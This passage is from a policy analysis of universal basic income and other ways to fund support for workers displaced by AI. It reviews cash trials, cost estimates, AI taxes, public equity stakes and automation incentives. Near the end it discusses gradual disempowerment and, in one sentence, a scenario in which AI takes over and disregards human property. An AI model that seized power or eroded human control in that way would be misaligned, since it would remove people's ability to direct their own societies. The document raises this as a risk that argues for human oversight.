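| Kenya | Roughly enough for basic needs | Few to replace | Every adult in a village | Up to 12 years |
| Alaska | $1,606 a year in 2019 | Mostly kept | Nearly all residents | No end date |

A payment that replaces a benefit of the same size adds no income for someone out of work, so Finland's experiment could not have shown the income effect found in the American trial. The choice of recipients matters too. In exploratory comparisons, OpenResearch's recipients cut their earnings less if they were below the poverty line or had children at home. A universal program would include many richer and childless people, whose earnings might fall more.

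The promised length of the payments could bias the results either way. Few people would give up a career for three years of payments, so short trials may understate how much a permanent income would reduce work. But people who know the money will stop may take time off while they can. In the OpenResearch study, the reduction in work grew over time, then seemed to shrink as the payments neared their end and recipients did more to look for jobs. Because of this pattern, the results can't safely be compared directly with permanent programs. In July 2026, the team added a plan to the AEA RCT Registry to study what happened after the payments ended.

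### Two readings of the same fall in hours

Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute considers the American results disappointing. He notes in Semafor that recipients worked less and had more leisure, but showed little sign of more successful entrepreneurship or lasting gains in mental health. The OpenResearch data support this description. Less work also means less tax revenue. Bernhard and colleagues estimate that the German government lost about €90 a month per recipient, or 7.5% of the payment, although the true loss could be zero.

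Supporters see the same fall as small. Recipients gave up about 5% of their working hours, far short of a mass exit from work. Vivalt and colleagues add that recipients must value this time off, because they chose it over more money. Critics who count only earnings and output will treat the time off as a pure loss.

Some supporters also think the trials measure the wrong things. The Economic Security Project's *Guaranteed Income* argues that long-run averages hide what cash does in a crisis. It cites a program for people leaving prison in which cash reduced parole violations by 41%. It also reports that homelessness among young people leaving foster care in New York City fell from 13% to 1% within a year. The second figure is a change over time, so it doesn't show how many would have found housing without the money. Still, losing a job to AI is a similar crisis, so the argument favors payments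 to people who have just lost their income over payments to everyone.

How much the fall in hours matters also depends on the demand for workers. While employers need people, each hour a recipient gives up reduces output. If AI had made much of that work unnecessary, the loss would be smaller, and people who stopped looking for jobs would leave more openings for those who wanted them. The trials are therefore a better argument against starting a large UBI now than against paying one after mass job loss.

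### What people lose besides pay

Even a payment that fully replaced a lost wage might leave people worse off. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on groups that already live without ordinary jobs. Losing a job involuntarily reduces life satisfaction and mental health by more than the lost income explains, and the harm grows the longer unemployment lasts. Day-to-day mood is often less affected.

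Work is not essential to a good life. Retirees generally report high wellbeing if they chose to stop working, and activities such as volunteering help them keep a sense of purpose. When unemployed people reach retirement age, their wellbeing can rise even if their income and routine stay the same. Much of the harm of unemployment therefore seems to come from having no choice and from failing to do what others expect.

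The effect of AI therefore depends on how many people lose their jobs. Someone out of work whose neighbors all have jobs would face the full stigma. If most people stopped working, the expectation to work might weaken, though Chan and colleagues expect it to persist for some time. After three years of cash payments, recipients in the OpenResearch study came to value work more and to think worse of people who don't work.

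Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind call payments such as UBI valuable but highly insufficient. They also recommend fast support after job loss and other sources of purpose, including volunteering, civic roles and public jobs. Public jobs have their own risks. In 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector. These jobs can sustain wellbeing, but they also make people dependent on the state and reluctant to accept lower pay elsewhere.

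The review selects its studies by judgment and compares groups that differ in many ways. Retirees, for instance, have usually had a career, unlike a 23-year-old who never finds a first job. But the review's main conclusion fits the German trial, where recipients kept their jobs. Bohmann and colleagues think this probably contributed to the recipients' better mental health. The best evidence that cash improves wellbeing therefore comes from people who received it on top of their wages.

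### Trials in a world that still has jobs

Nearly all these trials took place where recipients could find work if they wanted it. Recipients who cut back on work could return to it later, and those who lost a job could use the money while looking for another. No trial has given a permanent income to people whose work nobody wants any more.

Most trials also reached too few people to change the economy around them. If every adult in Dallas received $1,000 a month, landlords might raise rents, and employers might have to pay more for unpleasant work. Bernhard and colleagues say such effects are hard to predict from their results. The money also came from outside the trials. Around 140,000 private donors funded the German study, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, whereas a national program would have to collect taxes, which could change how much people work or invest.

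One of the main arguments for UBI in an automated economy remains untested. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, cites the futurist Martin Ford's view that if jobs no longer give consumers money to spend, something else must. This claim is about demand in a whole economy, so a trial with a thousand recipients can't test it. The programs in Kenya and Alaska come closer to testing it because they paid whole communities, but neither place had lost its jobs to machines.

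Pilots for workers affected by AI have begun, but they are tiny. In March 2026 two nonprofits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, launched the AI Dividend for workers who have lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI. According to Thubron's *$1,000-a-month basic income program launches for workers displaced by AI*, it pays 25 to 50 people $1,000 a month for a year. The initial $300,000 covers 25 people. BIEN (2026), an international basic income network, notes that the program doesn't meet its definition of a basic income. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) covers pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area that paid about $1,300 a month for a year, but it relies on a reporter's account of recipients' lives rather than a comparison with a control group.

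A more useful trial would recruit several thousand people soon after they lost jobs in occupations exposed to AI and promise them payments for at least five years. It could give some people cash alone and others the same cash plus an offer of paid public work or a volunteer placement. Comparing the groups would show whether people whose careers have ended need something to do as well as money.

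## What a guaranteed income would cost and who could pay for it

Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 340 million Americans would cost roughly $4.1 trillion a year. AI companies could not come close to paying that now. Most current proposals would therefore start smaller, take effect only after job losses, or give people a share in the companies.

### Gross cost and net cost

In Semafor, Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute estimates a lower cost of $3.7 trillion a year, about half of the federal budget. At $12,000 per person, that would cover about 308 million people, so the estimate must leave out roughly 30 million residents. Bourne doesn't say who they are, though excluding noncitizens would explain most of the difference. Paying only adults would cost about $3.1 trillion.

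All these figures are gross costs, meaning the total of the checks. The net cost is the amount that moves from people who pay more in new taxes than they receive to people who receive more than they pay. Suppose an economy has only three people, and a 20% income tax funds a payment of $12,000 to each:

| Earnings | Tax | Payment | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $12,000 | +$12,000 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
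| $120,000 | $24,000 | $12,000 | −$12,000 |

The gross cost is $36,000, but only $12,000 moves from one person to another. Comparing the gross cost with the federal budget, as Bourne does, therefore makes a UBI look more expensive than it would be for taxpayers as a group. But the gross cost determines the tax rate. The person earning $60,000 breaks even but keeps 20 cents less of every extra dollar, which is a reason to work less that the cash trials didn't test.

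Karger and colleagues asked economists about a universal basic income that would pay every adult $1,000 a month, funded by a 15% tax on goods and services. Americans spend about $21 trillion a year, so the tax would raise at most about $3.1 trillion. That would just cover the payments if nobody spent less and Congress exempted nothing. Someone who spent $80,000 a year would pay $12,000 in tax, the same amount they would receive.

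Paying only people who have lost work would cost far less than paying everyone. Economists' forecasts imply that rapid AI progress would eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050. Giving $12,000 a year to that many people would cost $120 billion, or 3% of the cost of a universal payment. But officials would have to decide who qualifies, and recipients would have less reason to look for a job because finding one would end their payments.

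### What AI companies could pay now

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing. At that rate, it would take in about $68 billion a year, less than 2% of $4.1 trillion. Distributing all of that revenue would give each American $200 a year. The company also made an operating loss that quarter, so a tax on its profits would have raised little or nothing.

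A tax on AI use would raise money even from companies without profits. Bill Gates has called for taxes on robots and on the tokens that AI models process, according to Fortune (2026). Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay a 10% tax on its token use. A 10% tax on Anthropic's sales would raise about $6.8 billion a year, or $20 per American. A tax at that rate would fund the whole UBI only if AI companies had annual sales of $41 trillion, which is more than the output of the US economy.

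The AI industry's sales are too small for AI taxes to fund a UBI now. But today's sales are a poor guide to what the industry could pay in 2030, since Anthropic's revenue grew about 12-fold in a year.

### Payments that wait for job losses

Alex Bores's AI Dividend would start paying "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", according to the policy memo quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Bores, in *AI Is Moving Fast*, names three possible triggers. He wants them to take the decision out of politicians' hands, but the essay sets no thresholds, and each trigger could misfire:

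- **A sustained fall in labor force participation.** Retirements alone could set off this trigger.
- **Falling wages in affected industries.** The evidence on wages so far is mixed, so this trigger might have missed the decline in hiring of young workers.
- **Rapid productivity growth from AI without matching job growth.** Restrictions on immigration also slow job growth, so this trigger could fire while everyone who wants a job has one.

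Anthropic (2026) bases its *Economic Policy Framework* mainly on the unemployment rate, which governments measure regularly and people understand. Its proposals grow with the damage:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all, wage insurance, training, tax credits for keeping staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, monthly relief for people who have used it up or can't find a first job |
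| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, possibly including a UBI |

The relief for people who never found a first job would fill an important gap in unemployment insurance. But the top tier is vague, because the framework doesn't specify whether it means the US unemployment peak of about 25% in the Great Depression or the 14.8% peak in April 2020. Anthropic also says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for that tier.

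The unemployment rate could stay fairly low even if AI put millions of people out of work. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI permanently reduces the number of workers by 6%, or about 10 million people. Most of them stop looking for work, so unemployment rises by only two percentage points over 30 years. That would take it from today's 4% to about 6%, well below Anthropic's 10% tier. Anthropic recognizes this problem and wants governments to track labor force participation, wages and underemployment too.

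A trigger designed for recessions would also miss a slow rise in unemployment. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending payments when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. That works well when jobs disappear quickly, but a rise of two points spread evenly over 30 years would never trigger the payments.

The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs would be a better measure of gradual losses, because retirement hardly affects it. But it would exclude graduates in their early twenties, who show the clearest signs of harm so far, so a government would need a separate measure for them. If legislators chose the wrong number, payments that grew gradually as employment fell would do less damage than payments triggered by a single threshold.

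Even a well-timed trigger does little good if the money arrives late. Since 1970 a federal program has extended unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment, but Anthropic notes that the program's triggers can act late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. During the pandemic, many states needed months to put such extensions into effect because their computer systems were old. Replacing those systems would also help in an ordinary recession, so it doesn't have to wait for evidence about AI.

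### Shares in AI companies

Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, with no trigger required. The tax would be payable in stock, and the shares would go into a public fund. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue.

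Sen. Bernie Sanders's proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would be worth about $7 trillion, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Paying out 5% a year would give each American about $1,030, or $86 a month. Paying $1,000 a month at the same rate would take a fund of about $82 trillion. The plan would share AI's gains, but nobody could live on the payments unless AI companies became far more valuable.

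The payments could also shrink. A company that loses money has little to pay out, so the fund might have to sell shares. The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* counts that possibility as an advantage. If the fund sold 5% of its shares each year and their price stayed the same, the payment would fall by 40% in ten years. Sanders's office points out that the companies, not the government, would bear any fall in their value. But a 25% fall in share prices would also cut recipients' yearly payment to about $770.

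Sanders also wants the fund to control AI. A seven-member commission would use the fund's voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public, and Sanders says the American people must be able to slow AI down. The commission would have more money to distribute when AI companies grew, but it would also be responsible for restraining them, a conflict much like the Atomic Energy Commission's.

Bores would have the government take a smaller stake through warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, and the government gets warrants to buy 10% of it at a price that values the company at $3 trillion. The warrants are worthless unless the company's value more than triples. If its value reaches $10 trillion, the warrants are worth about $700 billion.

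Bores expects the companies to become that valuable only if they replace a great deal of human labor, so the money would arrive when people needed it. But competition could keep AI cheap and its developers' profits low while the firms that use it lay off their staff.

Altman, who helped fund the cash trial in Texas and Illinois, has also taken an interest in shared ownership. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* that Altman met Sanders to discuss a public stake in companies such as OpenAI. A public fund can pay dividends, so he hasn't necessarily given up on cash payments.

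Anthropic would expand the investment accounts that the federal government now opens for newborns, and eventually cover all working-age adults. It wants to start early because they grow slowly. An account that begins with $1,000 and earns 7% a year holds about $2,000 after ten years. Anthropic accepts that the accounts can't make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

### Taxes that still work when wages shrink

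Faster growth would not automatically pay for a guaranteed income, because the US government taxes income from capital less than income from work. In the scenario with 6% fewer workers, Dynan and colleagues assume that AI makes the economy 35% larger after 30 years but that all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. They estimate that the government would collect only about 15% of it. Federal debt would then reach about 126% of GDP, below the 175% projected without the extra growth but above today's 101%. If workers in the richest fifth shared the gains with owners of capital, the average tax rate would be about 26%, and debt would therefore fall to about 81% of GDP.

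*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) summarizes work by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood on which taxes could replace those on wages. Korinek and Lockwood argue that while wages are shrinking, governments should turn first to a consumption tax, because it also reaches people who live on capital income and doesn't discourage investment if its rate stays constant. If AI systems later use much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption, they argue, governments will have to tax capital directly.

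An invented economy with an output of $100 illustrates why the order matters:

| | Today | Wages have shrunk | AI uses most of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60 | $20 | $5 |
| Capital income | $40 | $80 | $95 |
| Household consumption | $70 | $70 | $30 |
| Revenue from a 25% wage tax | $15 | $5 | $1 |
| Revenue from a 20% consumption tax | $14 | $14 | $6 |
| Revenue from a 15% tax on capital income | $6 | $12 | $14 |

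Consumption taxes usually take a larger share of income from poor people than from rich people, because poor people spend most of what they have. But if the government divides the revenue equally among everyone, poor people get back more than they pay, because they spend less than average.

In a model by Growiec and colleagues, output requires both physical capital, such as chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. Once AI can do all the thinking, companies can copy it onto whatever hardware they have. Hardware then becomes the scarce input and earns nearly all the income, while the shares going to wages and AI software approach zero.

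A token tax could reduce inequality at first but would eventually raise very little. Taxes on capital would remain effective, and so would universal basic capital, which gives everyone shares that they can't sell. A UBI would remain effective only if it grew with capital income. A UBI fixed at $12,000 a year that started at 11% of output would be worth less than 2% of output after 20 years if the economy grew by 10% a year.

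The paper doesn't predict when any of this might happen, and it assumes that income roughly follows what each input contributes. A company with a monopoly on the best model might keep earning large profits from software. Still, the argument is a reason for a public fund to own data centers, chipmakers and robot manufacturers as well as AI developers. Owners of capital can move it abroad, so high taxes on it would work better if countries coordinated them.

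### Could AI profits alone fund a UBI?

In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, Nayebi (2025) calculates how productive AI would have to be to fund a UBI without new taxes, even if it created no new jobs. The UBI would pay each adult $12,000 a year, about 11% of GDP. The government can afford it if:

public share × (1 − operating costs) × capital's share of GDP is at least 11%

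Capital's share rises as AI gets better at the tasks it automates. Nayebi sets the public share at 14.5%, roughly the effective US corporate tax rate, and operating costs at around 60% of AI income. He concludes that AI would need to be five to six times as productive as earlier automation to fund a guaranteed income. AI would reach that level around 2028 if its abilities doubled every year, or around 2052 if they doubled every ten years.

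With these numbers, the government collects 14.5% × 40%, or 5.8%, of capital's income. Collecting 11% of GDP would require capital's income to be 190% of GDP, so the result cannot be right, because capital cannot receive more than the whole economy produces. However productive AI became, today's tax share could fund only about half of this UBI.

The plan could become possible if the government took a larger share of capital's income. If that share were a third and operating costs were 50%, capital would need to receive 66% of GDP. The median economist expects only 55% by 2050, even with rapid AI progress. The model is therefore evidence that a UBI would need much higher taxes on capital, more than it is evidence that AI will soon fund one by itself.

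Nayebi also finds that monopolies make a UBI easier to fund, because they earn larger profits that the government can tax. But those profits come from higher prices, which would reduce what the UBI could buy.

### Why payments don't slow automation

Competition might push firms to automate more than is good even for their own profits. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model an industry whose workers are also its customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, but the worker then spends less, and every firm in the industry loses sales.

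The spending lost for each automated job is:

wage × share of income spent in the industry × share of lost income that the worker doesn't recover

Suppose a job pays $100, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their income through new work or benefits. Each lost job then reduces the industry's sales by $35. If AI does the job for $30, the firm that automates it saves $70. If seven equal firms share the lost sales equally, that firm loses $5 of the $35. Automating the job is therefore worth $65 to that firm but $35 to all seven together.

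Firms automate the easiest jobs first. If the extra cost of fitting AI into the work rises by $1 for each percentage point of jobs automated, every firm will automate 65% of its jobs, even though all of them would earn more if they all stopped at 35%. No firm stops early, because the other firms' layoffs would still reduce its sales.

A universal basic income raises every firm's sales by the same amount, however many workers the firm replaces, so firms still automate 65% of jobs. A tax on profits doesn't reduce automation either, because the choice that gives the highest profit before tax also gives the highest profit after it. A tax of $30 per automated job would bring automation down to 35%.

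If support for displaced workers replaced 60% of their lost income instead of 30%, the excess automation would fall from 30 percentage points to about 17. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore warn against applying their result to every kind of UBI.

The model is more useful for understanding how each policy would work than for judging whether firms automate too much now, because it assumes that displaced workers end up poorer. If they found better-paid jobs instead, firms would automate too little, and a subsidy would be the right policy. An automation tax would be hard to collect, because officials would have to determine which jobs AI had replaced. A token tax is simpler, but it would also apply to uses of AI that replace nobody, such as a nurse using it to write notes.

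### Slowing AI while depending on its profits

Strict controls would shrink the AI profits that Sanders wants to share, as the R Street Institute warned. How much this matters depends on who receives the money and on whether controls slow job loss as much as they reduce profits. Suppose that, without controls, AI taxes would raise $500 billion a year and 20 million people would lose their jobs:

| | AI tax revenue | $12,000 for each displaced worker | $12,000 for everyone |
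|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | $500 billion | $240 billion | $4.1 trillion |
| Controls halve both profits and job loss | $250 billion | $120 billion | $4.1 trillion |
| Controls halve profits only | $250 billion | $240 billion | $4.1 trillion |

Payments to displaced workers remain affordable in all three cases, though barely in the last. A UBI costs the same no matter how few people lose their jobs, so if AI revenue falls, other taxes must cover more of the cost.

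Controls on training could have the effect shown in the last row, because companies could keep replacing staff with the models they already had. Safety rules might also raise costs. Nayebi calculates that if heavier oversight raised operating costs from 50% to 75% of AI income, AI would have to be about 60% more productive to fund the same UBI. His threshold is unreliable, but higher costs would still leave less to tax.

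*The AI Layoff Trap* partly answers R Street. In the paper's seven-firm example, limiting automation to 35% of jobs would raise each firm's gain from automation to about $6.10 per job, up from about $1.60. AI developers would sell less, but the firms that used AI would have more profit to tax.

A government could also slow the use of AI rather than its development. If unemployment reached about 10%, Anthropic would support rules and incentives to limit how quickly firms displace workers, provided these measures applied to every firm. They would protect jobs more directly than a pause in training, but would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

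Funding payments from AI profits could also weaken support for development controls. If everyone received a yearly dividend from AI companies, voters would have a reason to oppose a pause in AI development, since it would reduce their dividend.

### Gradual disempowerment

Job loss could also lead to catastrophe by itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. People have influence over governments and companies because governments need their work and taxes, and companies need them as employees and customers. If AI gradually took over those roles, governments and companies would have less reason to serve people, who might eventually be unable to reverse the change. Such a lasting loss of human control is one of the catastrophes that development controls are meant to prevent.

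A guaranteed income would protect people from poverty but not necessarily protect their influence, because those who live on transfers have no work to withhold in a strike. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) suggest that democracy and the welfare state may have flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed educated workers, who could then organize.

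They also give a reason to doubt this argument, since nearly every rich country supports large groups whose labor has little market value, especially the elderly. But Dynan and colleagues explain that Social Security and Medicare have more political protection than other benefits because Americans think workers have earned them. People who had never been able to find work could not make that claim, so the precedent applies less well to them.

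In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, 39% preferred guaranteed public jobs in a world where machines did almost all paid work, while 31% preferred a UBI. Public jobs could give people income and a routine, but they would not solve the problem either, because a strike would put little pressure on the government if AI could do the same work.

Owning capital might protect people better than a universal basic income (UBI). Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. A UBI gives the least, since citizens can influence companies only by voting for the politicians who regulate them. With a public fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder. Universal basic capital lets citizens vote their own shares and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. At the extreme, each citizen could hold a switch that could shut down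 some machines, much as workers can stop production by striking. Trammell and Ho admit that this might sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous.

Even shares are only as secure as the courts and police that enforce property rights. Growiec and colleagues note that if AI took over and disregarded human property, policies for sharing income would be irrelevant. So neither a UBI nor universal ownership can replace controls that keep AI under human direction.

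The evidence for gradual disempowerment is mostly theoretical, because no society has yet stopped needing human labor. Oil states are the nearest comparison. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, while several Gulf monarchies have paid their citizens generously but given them little political power. These countries differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that political rights are safer if people secure them before the money arrives. If so, people should secure their claim to AI's gains while governments and companies still need their work.
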